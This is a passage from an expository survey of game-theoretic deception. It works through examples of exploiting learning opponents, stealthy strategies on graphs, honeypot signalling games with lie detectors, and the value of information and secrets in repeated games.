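Suppose the guard knows that both sites are worth 3 and uses ERM, choosing A in a tie. This guard defends the site with more past raids, so the attacker can alternate between B and A, starting with B, and always hit the undefended site, as it could against the guard who considered only two kinds of attacker. The attacker earns 3 every round, compared with 1.5 from the best announced strategy, so the deception bonus is 1.5 a round.

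If the guard believes that B is worth only 1, the same rule keeps the guard at A until raids on B exceed three times the raids on A. After two opening raids, the attacker can repeat the cycle B, B, B, A and find the undefended site every time. Three raids in four hit B, exactly as the guard forecast, so a test of frequencies would not detect the deception, although Ganzfried's runs test would. The guard could also detect it from recorded losses, which would average 1.5 a round, twice the forecast, because the guard's position now depends on the attacker's past moves. The bonus from deception about the order of raids is smaller in this case, at 0.75 a round, because an attacker who announced a plan to hit B three times in four would already earn 2.25 from a guard with the wrong values.

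#### When the bonus grows and when it is zero

In one of Ahmadi and colleagues' games, the bonus grows with the number of rounds even though no payoff is large. Each player picks heads or tails. The opponent wins 1 from the deceiver if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. The opponent can also sit out, which gives the deceiver nothing and the opponent a tiny reward. The best strategy to announce is a coin flip, but the opponent then sits out and the deceiver earns 0. The deceiver earns more by alternating between tails and heads. The opponent starts with heads and loses, then chooses tails to match the record of the deceiver's choices and loses again. The record is now level, so the opponent sits out while the deceiver plays tails for nothing. This puts tails ahead in the record, so the opponent chooses tails and the deceiver wins with heads. From then on the deceiver wins 1 in every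 second round, so the bonus is about half the number of rounds.

The bonus is zero when the opponent has an action that is best whatever the deceiver does. In one example, the deceiver would gain 10 if the opponent chose the other action, but no history of play could lead the opponent to choose it. The deceiver therefore plays the best response to the action the opponent always takes.

Planning a deception may require giving up payoffs now to earn more later. In another game, a deceiver who plays the best response to the opponent's next move in every round earns 1 a round. If it instead plays a worthless action every other round, it can collect a prize in the rounds between, and a prize of 10 brings its average to 5. Preparation can also take many rounds. One game, built from the prime numbers 11, 13, 17 and 19, gives the deceiver a payoff only once the opponent's scores for its other actions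 all cancel out exactly. This takes at least 12,901 rounds, although the deceiver has only five actions.

#### Finding the best sequence

Since the opponent ignores order, the deceiver only has to remember how many times it has played each action. For each combination of counts, a program can work out the best total payoff so far, starting from the first round. The guard's game has about 5,150 combinations over 100 rounds, so an ordinary computer solves it immediately. With ten actions instead of two, there would be about 47 trillion. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding a sequence against ERM that earns even a fixed fraction of the best possible total is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games, so the growth is not just a flaw of this method. An approximate plan may still earn a high payoff in a particular game.

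Planning is easier when the opponent remembers only the last m rounds. The deceiver can divide the game into blocks of m rounds, and the opponent's behaviour in each block depends only on that block and the one before it. If no payoff is negative, either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered blocks of the best plan earn at least half of its total. The deceiver can therefore use every second block only to set up the next one and still be sure of at least half the best total. If the deceiver doesn't know which counting rule the opponent follows, it can prepare the best sequence for each candidate rule and learn by trial which sequence earns the most, as a gambler does with slot machines. This method needs a neutral action that gives both players a payoff of zero, which the deceiver repeats to clear the opponent's memory.

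Ahmadi and colleagues estimated the typical size of the bonus by generating random games with payoffs between −1 and 1 and running 500 trials for each setting. The average bonus was large in zero-sum games and consistently small in games where the players' payoffs were unrelated. It grew with the number of actions in the zero-sum games, and roughly in line with the number of rounds in both kinds of game. They suggest that more actions make the deceiver more likely to have a strong reply to each of the opponent's moves, and that unrelated payoffs leave more outcomes that suit both players.

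These figures are for an opponent who is easy to exploit. ERM is deterministic, so the deceiver can predict it perfectly, and the opponent never checks whether the counts are a fair summary of the record. The same paper cites earlier research on learning rules that never allow a bonus.

### Exploiting an opponent's experiments

Some learners don't track the other player's moves. They vary their own actions slightly at random and move in whatever direction lowers their costs. They learn from "bandit feedback", meaning that they see only the cost of the action they played. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) shows how an opponent can corrupt such learning if information about the random variations leaks. In its example, two players share two resources, and each player's costs rise with the other's use. When the victim tries using a little more, the deceiver sees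 a noisy signal of this and uses a little more at the same moment. The victim's costs rise by more than its own change would explain, so the victim learns to use less. The deceiver never alters the victim's cost measurements and makes only moves the game allows.

The victim is in effect estimating the wrong slope. Let J₁ be the victim's cost, c the strength of the deceiver's copying and Γ a measure of how well the leaked signal tracks the victim's variations. With one-dimensional actions, the victim's estimate settles on average near

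(effect of the victim's action on J₁) + c × Γ × (effect of the deceiver's action on J₁).

The second term should not be there, and it doesn't disappear when the variations get smaller. Tang and colleagues prove that, if the copying is not too strong, play converges close to a new steady state, which they call a deceptive Nash equilibrium. In the resource example, the deceiver intercepted the signal in 75% of rounds and set c to 0.8. The victim's use fell from 0.67 to 0.48 for the first resource and from 2 to 1.44 for the second. The deceiver's cost fell by about 1.15, and the victim's rose by about 0.77 under the same cost formulas. The deceiver gains only if its copying shifts the victim's behaviour and that behaviour affects the deceiver's own cost. Stronger copying can shift the outcome further, but it also weakens the forces that make play converge.

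The victim wrongly assumes that the other player's moves are independent of the victim's own random variations. Tang and colleagues simulated three defences, and each restored the normal outcome. The victim can redraw its variation after the leak, or flip its sign with probability one half. A one-round delay between the variation and the leak also works, because the signal then contains no information about the current round.

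### Deception that contradicts nothing

The attacker who hits B exactly three times in four gains without departing from the guard's forecast. More generally, in stealthy deception the deceiver uses only moves that fit what the misled player believes, at least until it is too late for that player to respond.

#### Hiding until the last move

A deceiver can make an opponent who uses swap learning believe a false threat with one insincere move, but the move works only from certain outcomes, and play may start at a different one. Gharesifard and Cortés work out how the deceiver can reach a suitable outcome without revealing anything to the opponent.

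They represent the mark's model of the game as a network of outcomes. An arrow leads from one outcome to another if the mark thinks a rational player would make that move. A stealthy sequence follows the arrows until the final, insincere move, so the mark has no reason to revise the model before then.

Suppose the deceiver wants to stop the mark from moving from x to y. Gharesifard and Cortés prove that a stealthy sequence can do this exactly when two conditions are met:

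1. There is an outcome u, which the deceiver could reach from y, that the mark likes less than x.
2. Play can reach, along the arrows, a launching point from which the deceiver can move to u. The mark must believe that the deceiver likes this launching point at least as much as y.

The deceiver's move from the launching point to u then plants the threat, and the mark stays at x.

The deceiver doesn't control the mark's moves on the way to the launching point, so it has to estimate how likely they are. Gharesifard and Cortés propose a cautious rule. For each opening move, the deceiver finds the probability of the least likely route to a launching point, then picks the move for which that probability is highest. If the mark leaves the planned route, the deceiver recalculates from the new position.

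In one example game with 50 outcomes, the mark has five actions and the deceiver has ten. Play starts at outcome 14, and the deceiver wants to stop the mark from moving from outcome 29 to outcome 26. There are four launching points and three possible threats. Under the rule, the deceiver moves to 24, from which it expects play to pass through 25 and 40 to launching point 36 with probability 0.52. A move from there to outcome 11 plants the threat. The probability covers only that route, so the deceiver may still succeed by another. It also depends on the deceiver's guess that the mark favours the outcomes the mark likes best.

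#### False labels on a graph

Researchers in robotics and network security often model a conflict as a game on a graph, in which players move a marker between points called states. The first player wins by reaching a goal state, and the second player tries to prevent this. In *Deceptive Labeling*, Kulkarni, Luo and colleagues (2020) let the second player be wrong about which state is the goal, as a network attacker may be when some machines are decoys. The first player knows about the mistake.

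One example has eight states, numbered 0 to 7. The first player's goal is state 5, but the second player thinks it is state 2. At state 4, the second player chooses between states 3 and 5. Moving to 3 would keep the first player away from the real goal. But the first player can move from 3 to 2, so the second player believes that 3 loses and 5 is safe. It therefore moves to 5, and the first player wins.

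Kulkarni and colleagues call a strategy stealthy if, until the first player reaches a state from which victory is certain, it uses only moves that would be rational in the second player's perceived game. Without deception, the first player can force a win from states 5, 6 and 7. With stealthy deception, the first player can also force a win from state 4. At state 1, the second player can move to 0 or 4, and both look acceptable. If the second player always picked 0, it would never lose. But if it picks each acceptable move with some positive probability, it eventually moves to 4, so the first player wins with probability 1 from every state reachable from the start.

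The model therefore relies heavily on the assumption of random choice. That assumption is reasonable for a player who can see no difference between the moves, but such a player could still choose out of habit. The model also assumes that the misled player learns nothing from visiting a decoy. Kulkarni and colleagues list relaxing this second assumption as future work.

Later papers extend the approach. *Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs* (2024) plans where to place traps and fake targets together with the stealthy strategy that exploits them. *Decoy Allocation Games on Graphs with Temporal Logic Objectives* had already considered hidden decoys. *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception* (2021) studies hidden moves instead of hidden goals. It distinguishes strategies that guarantee a win within a limited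 number of steps from those that win eventually with probability 1.

All these graph models define stealth by which moves are possible in the misled player's model, ignoring how often those moves should occur. By that standard, an attacker who always hits B is perfectly stealthy, since the guard considers each raid on B rational, but the guard's likelihood-ratio test catches this attacker in eleven rounds. The definition works well where rational play means choosing from a set of acceptable moves. Where players randomise with particular probabilities, a deceiver who relies on it may be caught by anyone who counts how often each move occurs.

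### Choosing when to reveal a hidden move

A deceiver can also accept that the opponent will notice the deception and choose the best moment to be noticed. Shi and colleagues plan for this in their football game, where one player can jump two cells at once and the opponent doesn't know it. The deceiver begins by playing the equilibrium of the game the opponent perceives, and chooses when, if at all, to make a single switch to its equilibrium strategy for the true game.

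The opponent watches for the switch with a CUSUM score, a running total of evidence that falls back to zero whenever play fits the forecast. The deceiver plans with a state that includes the position on the field, the opponent's current score and whether the switch has happened. If the score passes the threshold, the calculation stops and gives the deceiver the equilibrium payoff of the true game from that position. The robot that planned around an observer's guesses also included the observer's beliefs in its state.

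Two pessimistic assumptions make the result a lower bound on what the deceiver can expect. Shi and colleagues assume that the opponent learns the whole truth at the moment of detection, though the opponent may know for a while that the model is wrong without knowing how. They also give the opponent's detector the exact strategy the deceiver will switch to.

The opponent may detect the switch before seeing the hidden move. In one version of the game, the deceiver can pass through a cell that the opponent thinks is a wall. The opponent expects the deceiver to go to the top row and goes there to intercept. The deceiver heads for the bottom corridor from the start, so its route departs from the opponent's forecast before it uses the secret passage.

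In the main game, the deceiver sometimes waits until the opponent feels safe. In one position, the opponent has the ball and believes that moving left is certain to win. When the opponent moves left, the deceiver jumps down two cells into the same cell and has an even chance of taking the ball. An opponent who knew about the jump would not have moved left.

The value of the deception is the deceiver's gain over the equilibrium of the true game. It ranges from 0 to 72 points out of 100, depending on the starting position, and is higher when the opponent starts with the ball. Shi and colleagues interpret the top figure as a gain of about 70 percentage points in the probability of winning. But their planning problem scores a win as 1 and a loss as −1, so the probability may rise by only about half that much.

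Much of the value comes from the opponent's delay in detecting the switch. Against an opponent who keeps following the perceived game, a plan that accounted for the delay earned up to 47 points more than one that assumed immediate detection. Being wrong about the detector's threshold made little difference. A plan made for a threshold of 2 lost less than 5% of its value when the real threshold was 1, 5, 8 or 12. This result covers only errors about the threshold, and an opponent using a different kind of test could be much harder to predict.

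*Reactive Synthesis of Sensor Revealing Strategies in Hypergames on Graphs* (2024) applies a similar idea to a hidden sensor. The sensor's owner chooses when to reveal it and can exploit the time the opponent takes to react. As in the football game, the planning states record the position and what each player knows and believes.

### Lies that can set off an alarm

In a signalling game, a sender knows a fact that the receiver doesn't. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action. In the standard version, lying carries no penalty and nothing in the message reveals a lie. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds a detector that gives a warning with probability β when the message is a lie and α when it is true. The detector may be software, such as a phishing filter, or it may represent the clues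 that liars tend to give off.

The main example is a network defender who runs production systems and honeypots, which are decoy machines for studying intruders. Production systems are normally busy and honeypots normally idle. The defender can make a honeypot look busy with simulated traffic, or make a production system look idle. The attacker sees whether a system looks busy or idle, may get a warning that someone has faked this, and then attacks or withdraws. The attacker wants to hit production systems and avoid honeypots, and the defender wants the opposite.

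#### Working out an equilibrium

Suppose 28% of systems are honeypots, and the detector has β = 0.9 and α = 0.3. The attacker gains 15 from making the right choice instead of the wrong one at a production system, and 22 at a honeypot. In equilibrium, the attacker believes a system's appearance when there is no warning and randomises when there is one. The defender has to choose its lies so that the attacker is indifferent after a warning.

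Let d be the probability that the defender makes a production system look idle, and h the probability that it leaves a honeypot looking idle. When a busy-looking system sets off a warning, the attacker is indifferent if

0.72 × (1 − d) × 0.3 × 15 = 0.28 × (1 − h) × 0.9 × 22.

The left side weighs the chance that this is an honest production system that raised a false alarm, and the right side the chance that it is a disguised honeypot. The matching condition for an idle-looking system with a warning is

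0.72 × d × 0.9 × 15 = 0.28 × h × 0.3 × 22.

The solution is d ≈ 0.09 and h ≈ 0.47. The defender disguises about one production system in eleven and slightly more than half of the honeypots. (A modeller should solve these conditions directly. The formula in the paper's theorem for this kind of detector gives 0.06 and 0.77, which disagrees with the conditions in its appendix and with its own case study.)

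The attacker's randomising has to leave the defender indifferent too. Let x be the probability that the attacker withdraws from a busy-looking system after a warning, and y the same probability for an idle-looking one. For a production system, honesty and disguise must be equally likely to make the attacker withdraw, and likewise for a honeypot:

0.3x = 0.1 + 0.9y

0.9x = 0.7 + 0.3y

This gives x = 5/6 and y = 1/6. The attacker then chooses correctly 75% of the time at both kinds of system, whatever the defender does. Pawlick and colleagues prove in general that the receiver's equilibrium payoff does not depend on the sender's strategy. An attacker who plays this way is therefore protected against a defender who is irrational or has a different plan.

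#### What the detector changes

First, a good detector can rule out equilibria in which the defender makes every system look the same. With no detector, the defender could make every system look busy in equilibrium, whatever the share of honeypots, and the attacker would ignore appearances. With this detector, no such equilibrium exists when honeypots make up between 19% and 67% of systems. For example, if every system looks busy and the attacker trusts appearances unless there is a warning, a disguised honeypot fools the attacker only 10% of the time. A honeypot that looked idle would set off a false alarm 30% of the time, and the attacker would then take it for a disguised production system and attack. The defender would therefore stop disguising honeypots.

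A detector that catches most lies also encourages more honesty than one that avoids false alarms, even when the two are equally good at telling lies from truth. Suppose the attacker's stakes are equal at both kinds of system. With β = 0.9 and α = 0.3, the attacker is unsure only after a warning, so honest messages and lies must cause equally many warnings. A lie is three times as likely to cause one, so the defender sends three honest messages for each lie. With β = 0.7 and α = 0.1, the attacker is unsure only when there is no warning. Honest messages cause no warning 90% of the time and lies 30% of the time, so the defender sends three lies for each honest message. The attacker makes the right choice 75% of the time in both cases, so someone designing a detector has to know whether honest messages or good decisions matter.

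Among detectors of equal quality, the receiver does best with one that misses lies as often as it raises false alarms. With β = 0.8 and α = 0.2, which has the same gap of 0.6 between the two rates, the attacker would be right 80% of the time. Pawlick and colleagues base the general claim on numerical experiments and leave a proof for later.

Their most surprising finding is that the deceiver sometimes benefits from a more accurate detector, because it makes the attacker more cautious. Suppose only 10% of systems are honeypots. With a detector of β = 0.9 and α = 0.3, the attacker does best to ignore the warnings and attack every system. With a better detector, say β = 0.95 and α = 0.1, the attacker does better by heeding the warnings. By the same calculation as above, the attacker then withdraws from 9.5% of production systems and attacks only 9.5% of honeypots. The defender saves some production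 systems but catches far fewer intruders. Since production systems are nine times as common, the defender comes out ahead if the loss from an attacked production system is more than about 1.06 times the gain from trapping an intruder. But in their example where 40% of the systems were honeypots, the defender did best with the least accurate of the three detectors they compared.

Pawlick and Zhu (2017) reported some of these effects earlier in a shorter study of the same model, *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security using Signaling Games*. They found that evidence always helped the attacker, who could ignore it, and sometimes helped the defender.

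#### A receiver who has the right model

The receiver in these games can be wrong about a particular system but has the right model, as does the attacker in Pan and colleagues' game, so there is no mismatch to detect. In the equilibrium above, about 3% of the busy-looking systems with no warning are honeypots, as the attacker expects. The defender would lose nothing by announcing the whole strategy in advance, so there is no deception bonus.

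The counting guard, the mark and the misled player on a graph all have models that leave out the truth. In a signalling game, the receiver already knows how much weight to give a warning that one message may be false. An alarm in the guard's game means that the guard's forecasts are unreliable, including those the guard would use to decide what to do next. A modeller who uses a signalling game for the guard's problem would underestimate how much a deceiver can gain, because the guard in that model would already know about attackers who value B at 3 and how common they are.

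## What information and detection are worth

A deceiver gains only while the misled player fails to learn something, so a test, a sensor or a tip-off should be valuable to the misled player. Information can have negative value in a game because the opponent may react to what the player has learned, but its value is never negative when there is no opponent.

### Information without an opponent

Suppose a storm will flood one of the guard's two sites tonight, each with equal probability, and the guard has enough sandbags for one. The guard loses 3 if the unprotected site floods, and so loses 1.5 on average. If a forecast names the right site three times in four, a guard who follows it loses 0.75 on average, so the forecast is worth 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. In general, the value of a signal is the average payoff from choosing after seeing it, minus the average payoff from the best choice without it.

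This value can't fall below zero, because the guard can ignore the forecast. But it can be zero even when the signal changes the guard's beliefs. An exercise in Liang's *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) amounts to adding a second, independent forecast of the same quality. When the two forecasts agree, the guard becomes 90% sure of the site instead of 75%, but would have protected it after the first forecast anyway. When they disagree, the guard considers both sites equally likely. The guard still picks the right site three times in four, so the second forecast is worth nothing. A third would be worth about 0.28, because it can settle a disagreement between the first two.

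In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell showed that one signal is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. A garbling is a signal that someone could produce by adding random errors to the original. For example, a messenger who reverses a forecast one time in ten turns a forecast that is right 75% of the time into one that is right 70% of the time, which is worth 0.6. If neither signal is a garbling of the other, the better choice depends on the decision.

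This result holds only if the guard's probabilities are right and the storm does not change course because the guard has read the forecast. The second condition can fail when the threat is an attacker, who can change course in response to what the guard has learned.

### When knowing more hurts

The lecture notes *Game theory lecture 6* (2012) include a game from Martin Osborne's textbook in which information hurts the player who has it. There are two equally likely states. The row player chooses top or bottom, and the column player chooses left, middle or right. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first. One adjustable payoff is set to 1/3.

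| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, top | 1, 2/3 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| State 1, bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2, top | 1, 2/3 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| State 2, bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

If neither player knows the state, the column player does best with left, since middle and right each give a payoff of 0 half the time. The row player expects this and chooses bottom, and each player gets 2.

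Now suppose the column player learns the state and the row player knows this. Whatever the row player does, the column player's best choice is right in state 1 and middle in state 2. Bottom would then earn the row player nothing, so the row player chooses top and both get 1. The column player would like to ignore the information and choose left, but can't make the row player believe it, because left is always a worse choice once the column player knows the state.

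*Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* (Liu, 2015) adds a version in which the column player learns the state but the row player still thinks nobody knows it. The row player chooses bottom, and the column player gets 3. Knowing the state is therefore worth +1 to the column player if that knowledge stays secret and −1 if it doesn't. According to *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations*, this happens because competitors are part of a player's environment, and investigating something other than the competitors can change how they behave.

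Information can also leave every player worse off. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) describes a game in which two players guess the colour of a card, the second after hearing the first. If only one player is right, that player gets $6, and if both make the same guess, they get $2 each. When neither has seen the card, the second player names the other colour and each averages $3. When both have seen it, both name the right colour and get $2 each.

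Knowing more can also lower bidders' profits in auctions. When bidders value an item equally and all know this, theory predicts that they will bid away their whole profit. Jamison and Karlan, in *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, ran auctions and found that bidders earned more when they didn't know each other's valuations.

A player who knows everything about the payoffs can earn less than an otherwise identical player who knows little. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) gives a game in which two players decide whether to invest. An investment earns x if both invest and x − 1 if only one does, where x is −1, 0.75 or 2 with equal probability. One player knows x. The other sees only a signal, which is bad when x is −1, good when x is 2, and equally likely to be good or bad when x is 0.75. This player invests only if the signal is good. When x is 0.75, the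 informed player always invests but can't tell whether the other will, and averages 0.25. The other player averages 0.375 because they never invest alone. Their payoffs are equal at the other two values of x.

### When knowing more helps

Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects that comparisons like Osborne's are between two different games. Neyman argues that both cases belong in one larger game, and proves that if only one player learns more, that player is never worse off in equilibrium in that larger game.

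In Osborne's game, suppose the row player assigns probability π to the column player knowing the state. Bottom then earns the row player 2(1 − π) on average and top earns 1, so the row player chooses bottom if π is below one half and top if it is above. When the row player chooses bottom, the column player gets 3 if they know the state and 2 if they don't. When the row player chooses top, those payoffs fall to 1 and 2/3, respectively. The column player is better off knowing the state in both cases, but worse off when the row player thinks they probably know it, even if they don't.

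Zero-sum games need no such adjustment. A player who learns more can still use every old strategy, so the payoff that player can guarantee never falls. In a zero-sum game the equilibrium payoff equals this guarantee, so it never falls either. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel prove this for a broad class of games, extending a result by Marcin Pęski. Pęski showed that a change in what the players know favours one player in every zero-sum game exactly when that player knows more, the opponent knows less, or both. Extra information also does no harm when all players want the same outcome, as in a team.

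*Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) shows that, for games in between, if the better-informed game has one outcome that is at least as good for every player as any other, that outcome is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with less information is better for anyone. The card game fails this condition because when one player gets $6, the other gets nothing. The paper also shows that whenever the best possible payoffs involve such a trade-off, there is a game with those payoffs in which at least one player prefers an equilibrium with less information.

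Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, study an outsider, the maven, who knows something that matters to the players. They define the inducible set as all the outcomes that the maven can make the only equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players, and derive the value of the maven's information from this set. A maven in Osborne's game could charge the column player up to 1 either for revealing the state secretly or for not revealing it openly.

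*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) proves that a small amount of extra information can have negative value in almost every game, unless the modeller restricts how the game may change. In one of its examples, moving first is an advantage, and the second player does worse by seeing the first player's move.

### Three prices for the guard's discovery

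The guard's game is zero-sum, so learning that B is worth 3 can't hurt a guard who then plays well. How much it helps depends on what the attacker knows.

If the attacker learns of the discovery, both players move to the true equilibrium. The guard's average loss falls from 2.25 a round to 1.5, so the discovery is worth 0.75 a round. If the attacker doesn't know and keeps hitting B, the guard can always defend B and lose nothing, which makes the discovery worth 2.25 a round. A careful attacker who hits B only three times in four, to match the guard's forecast, takes 1.875 a round from the mistaken guard. Against that attacker, the discovery is worth 0.375 a round if the attacker learns of it and 1.125 if not, because a guard who always defends B loses only when the attacker hits A.

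| Attacker's play | Loss before the discovery | Loss after an open discovery | Loss after a secret discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hits B | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Hits B three times in four | 1.875 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Flips a coin, unaware of the guard's error | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Secrecy triples the value of the discovery when the attacker hits B more than half the time. If the attacker hits B with probability r, an open discovery saves 1.5r − 0.75 and a secret one saves 4.5r − 2.25. When r is exactly 1/2, the discovery is worth nothing until the attacker finds out about the error.

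The guard can't get the higher value for long, because an attacker with a likelihood-ratio threshold of 20 will notice after three foiled raids. Over those three rounds, the guard saves 1.5 a round more than a coin flip would, or 4.5 in all. Exploiting the secret less often doesn't help here. If the guard defends B three rounds out of four, the attacker needs six rounds on average to notice, and the guard saves an extra 0.75 in each, again 4.5 in all. Over 100 rounds the whole discovery is worth about 79.5, of which 75 doesn't depend on secrecy.

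### Using a secret slowly

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the general theory of this problem in the 1960s, in work for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In their model, two players repeat a zero-sum game many times, and only one of them knows which version of the game they are playing. Both see every move, but the uninformed player doesn't see the payoffs.

Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, explains the theory with several two-state examples. The standard one applies to the two sites. Suppose one site holds something worth 1, the other is empty, and each is equally likely to be the full one. The attacker knows which site is full, but the guard knows only the odds. The attacker gains 1 by hitting the full site while the guard is at the other, and otherwise gains nothing.

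In a one-round game, the attacker should go straight to the full site. The guard is elsewhere half the time, so the attacker averages 1/2. But the guard then knows which site is full and stands there from the second round on, so the attacker gets nothing more. If the attacker instead ignores the secret and picks a site by coin flip every round, the guard learns nothing. The attacker then finds the full site undefended one time in four, whatever the guard does, and averages 1/4 per round. The two plans earn the same total over two rounds, but over 100 rounds ignoring the secret earns 25 and going straight to the full site earns 1/2.

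Aumann and Maschler proved that no plan in this game does better than 1/4 a round in the long run. In general, let p be the probability that the uninformed player gives to the first state, and let u(p) be the average payoff the informed player can guarantee while ignoring the secret. The informed player can also reveal part of the secret by choosing a first move with different probabilities in the two states. This splits p into several possible beliefs, which average to p if the uninformed player applies Bayes' rule correctly. The best long-run payoff is the highest average of u that any such split can produce. Plotted against p, this payoff is the concavification of u, the lowest curve that lies on or above u and never bends upwards.

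With the two sites, u(p) = p(1 − p). This curve bends downwards everywhere, so splitting the guard's belief lowers the average of u. In another of Renault's examples, the informed player's best move in each state is safe even after the opponent has worked out the state, so the informed player has no reason to hide it.

Renault also analyses the game with two payoff tables in which Alon and colleagues tested a deceiver. At even odds, the row player averages 0 by ignoring the secret and 0 in the long run by using it fully. The best plan is to pick one row at the start and keep to it. The row player picks top with probability 3/4 in game 1 and 1/4 in game 2. A column player who sees top then gives game 1 a probability of 3/4, and the average payoffs for top are

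0.75 × (4, 0, 2) + 0.25 × (0, 4, −2) = (3, 1, 1).

The column player now loses at least 1 on average whichever column they choose, and the case where the row player picks bottom is similar. The row player earns 1 a round forever by revealing half of the secret.

In shorter games the informed player can earn somewhat more. Renault's proof limits how far the uninformed player's beliefs can move in total, so for the two sites the informed player's average payoff over T rounds is at most 1/4 + 1/√T. Over 100 rounds, the secret adds at most 0.1 a round.

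Later work shows that the value of a secret depends on what opponents observe. In *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (2021), an informed player uses the same secret in two games at once. Revealing part of it is best in one game but lowers the guaranteed payoff in the other from 1/4 to 3/16. In *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, Waizmann (2022) studies an informed player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays briefly. The rule still holds if these opponents see all past moves, but if they see them imperfectly, the informed player can earn more than in the original model.

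The informed player in these models knows exactly what the opponent believes, but a guard who has found out B's value may not know whether the attacker suspects it. *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides* concerns a player who knows the payoffs but is unsure of the opponent's beliefs. Such a game need not have a value, meaning that the most a player can guarantee may differ from the least the opponent can hold that player to. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) find a similar gap when players care about some long-run feature of play other than the average payoff. The informed player can still guarantee the concavified amount, but the opponent may not be able to keep the informed player from getting more.

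### Secrets and data under a wrong model

In Aumann and Maschler's theory, the uninformed player has the right model. As Renault notes, that player has to know the informed player's strategy to work out what each move reveals. An uninformed player who is wrong about that strategy will draw the wrong conclusions, and the informed player can gain more than the theory's limit.

Suppose the guard wrongly thinks that the attacker doesn't know which site is full and picks a site at random each round. Raids then don't change the guard's belief about which site is full, so the guard keeps choosing a site by coin flip and the attacker can hit the full site every round. The attacker earns 1/2 a round instead of 1/4 until the guard tests the model. If the guard tests random raids against two alternatives, "always A" and "always B", the average of the two likelihood ratios exceeds 20 after six raids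 on the same site.

A guard who wrongly expects the attacker to go straight to the full site is easier to fool but notices the error sooner. The attacker raids the empty site first, the guard moves there for good, and the attacker takes the full site in the second round. The first raid was impossible under the guard's model, so the guard detects the mismatch at once.

With a wrong model, accurate data can make a player worse off even without an opponent who reacts. Suppose both sites are worth 3 and a thief hits B 60% of the time, independently each night. A guard with no records defends B and loses 1.2 a night. Now give the guard a true record of last night's raid. This guard knows the 60% rate but wrongly thinks that raids tend to alternate, with a 60% chance of A after a raid on B and a 90% chance of B after a raid on A. The guard therefore defends A after every raid on B, and the average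 loss rises to

0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 1.56.

The guard calculates that the record should reduce the loss to 0.84 and so values it at 0.36 a night, but the record actually adds 0.36 to the loss. A guard who knew that the nights were independent would ignore the record and be no worse off for having it.

A player's own estimate of the value of more information has the same weakness. Karabag and colleagues modelled a defender that picks sensors by how much uncertainty they would remove. In one of their examples, an agent is certain that it is in one state when it is in another, and its only sensor gives the same reading in both. Its measured uncertainty is zero, but its loss is as large as the problem allows.

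Free information can also look harmful to a player who has a range of probabilities instead of a single one and judges each option by its worst case. Suppose a bet pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads, so it is worth 0.5. A second event, independent of the coin, has an unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The player then learns that the coin landed heads if and only if this event happened. The probability of heads could now be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, so the player values the bet at 0.1. Statisticians call this effect dilation. Liu shows that it can make a player in a game prefer not to learn something, even if the opponent would never find out that the player had learned it.

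### The price of a better test

A test that gives fewer false alarms usually takes longer to detect real exploitation. The guard's losses from false alarms and from late detection can be measured in the same units. Suppose the guard sounds the alarm after a set number of consecutive raids on B, then flips a coin each round until a stocktake at round 100. An attacker who exploits the guard from the start takes an extra 0.75 in every round before the alarm. If B is really worth 1, a false alarm loses the guard 0.75 in every later round, assuming the attacker adapts at once. The table gives the guard's average extra loss over the 100 rounds.

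| Straight raids on B before an alarm | If the attacker exploits the guard | If the guard's forecast is right | If exploitation has a 50% chance | If exploitation has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 8.25 | 27.3 | 17.8 | 25.4 |
| 15 | 11.25 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 15 | 2.0 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 18.75 | 0.4 | 9.6 | 2.3 |
| No alarm | 75 | 0 | 37.5 | 7.5 |

If the chance of exploitation is 50%, the alarm should sound after a run of about 20. If the chance is only 10%, it should sound after about 25, and a guard whose alarm sounds after 11 does worse than one with no alarm. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which assumes the guard can ignore the alarm, whereas this guard always obeys it.

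Each doubling of the average time between false alarms allows a real exploiter about 2.4 more raids before an alarm, which adds 1.8 to the loss. A stocktake would reveal B's value immediately and without false alarms, so it is worth up to about 8.5 to the guard if exploitation has a 50% chance, and a little over 2 if it has a 10% chance.

The table probably overstates the damage from false alarms, because the attacker needs time to notice that the guard has switched to a coin flip. If B is worth only 1, the attacker will then move to A, which would show the guard that the alarm was false. But an attacker who values both sites at 3 earns 1.5 a round from either one while the guard flips a coin. Such an attacker can raid A at no loss until the guard returns to the old forecast, then start hitting B again. A guard who cancels alarms easily may be exploited this way repeatedly.

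The value of a test also depends on whether the attacker knows about it. If the attacker doesn't know about the run of 11, the test saves the guard 0.75 a round from the twelfth round on. If the attacker does know, it can avoid the alarm by occasionally raiding A, and the test saves the guard only 0.14 a round.

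## Checking the models against how people play

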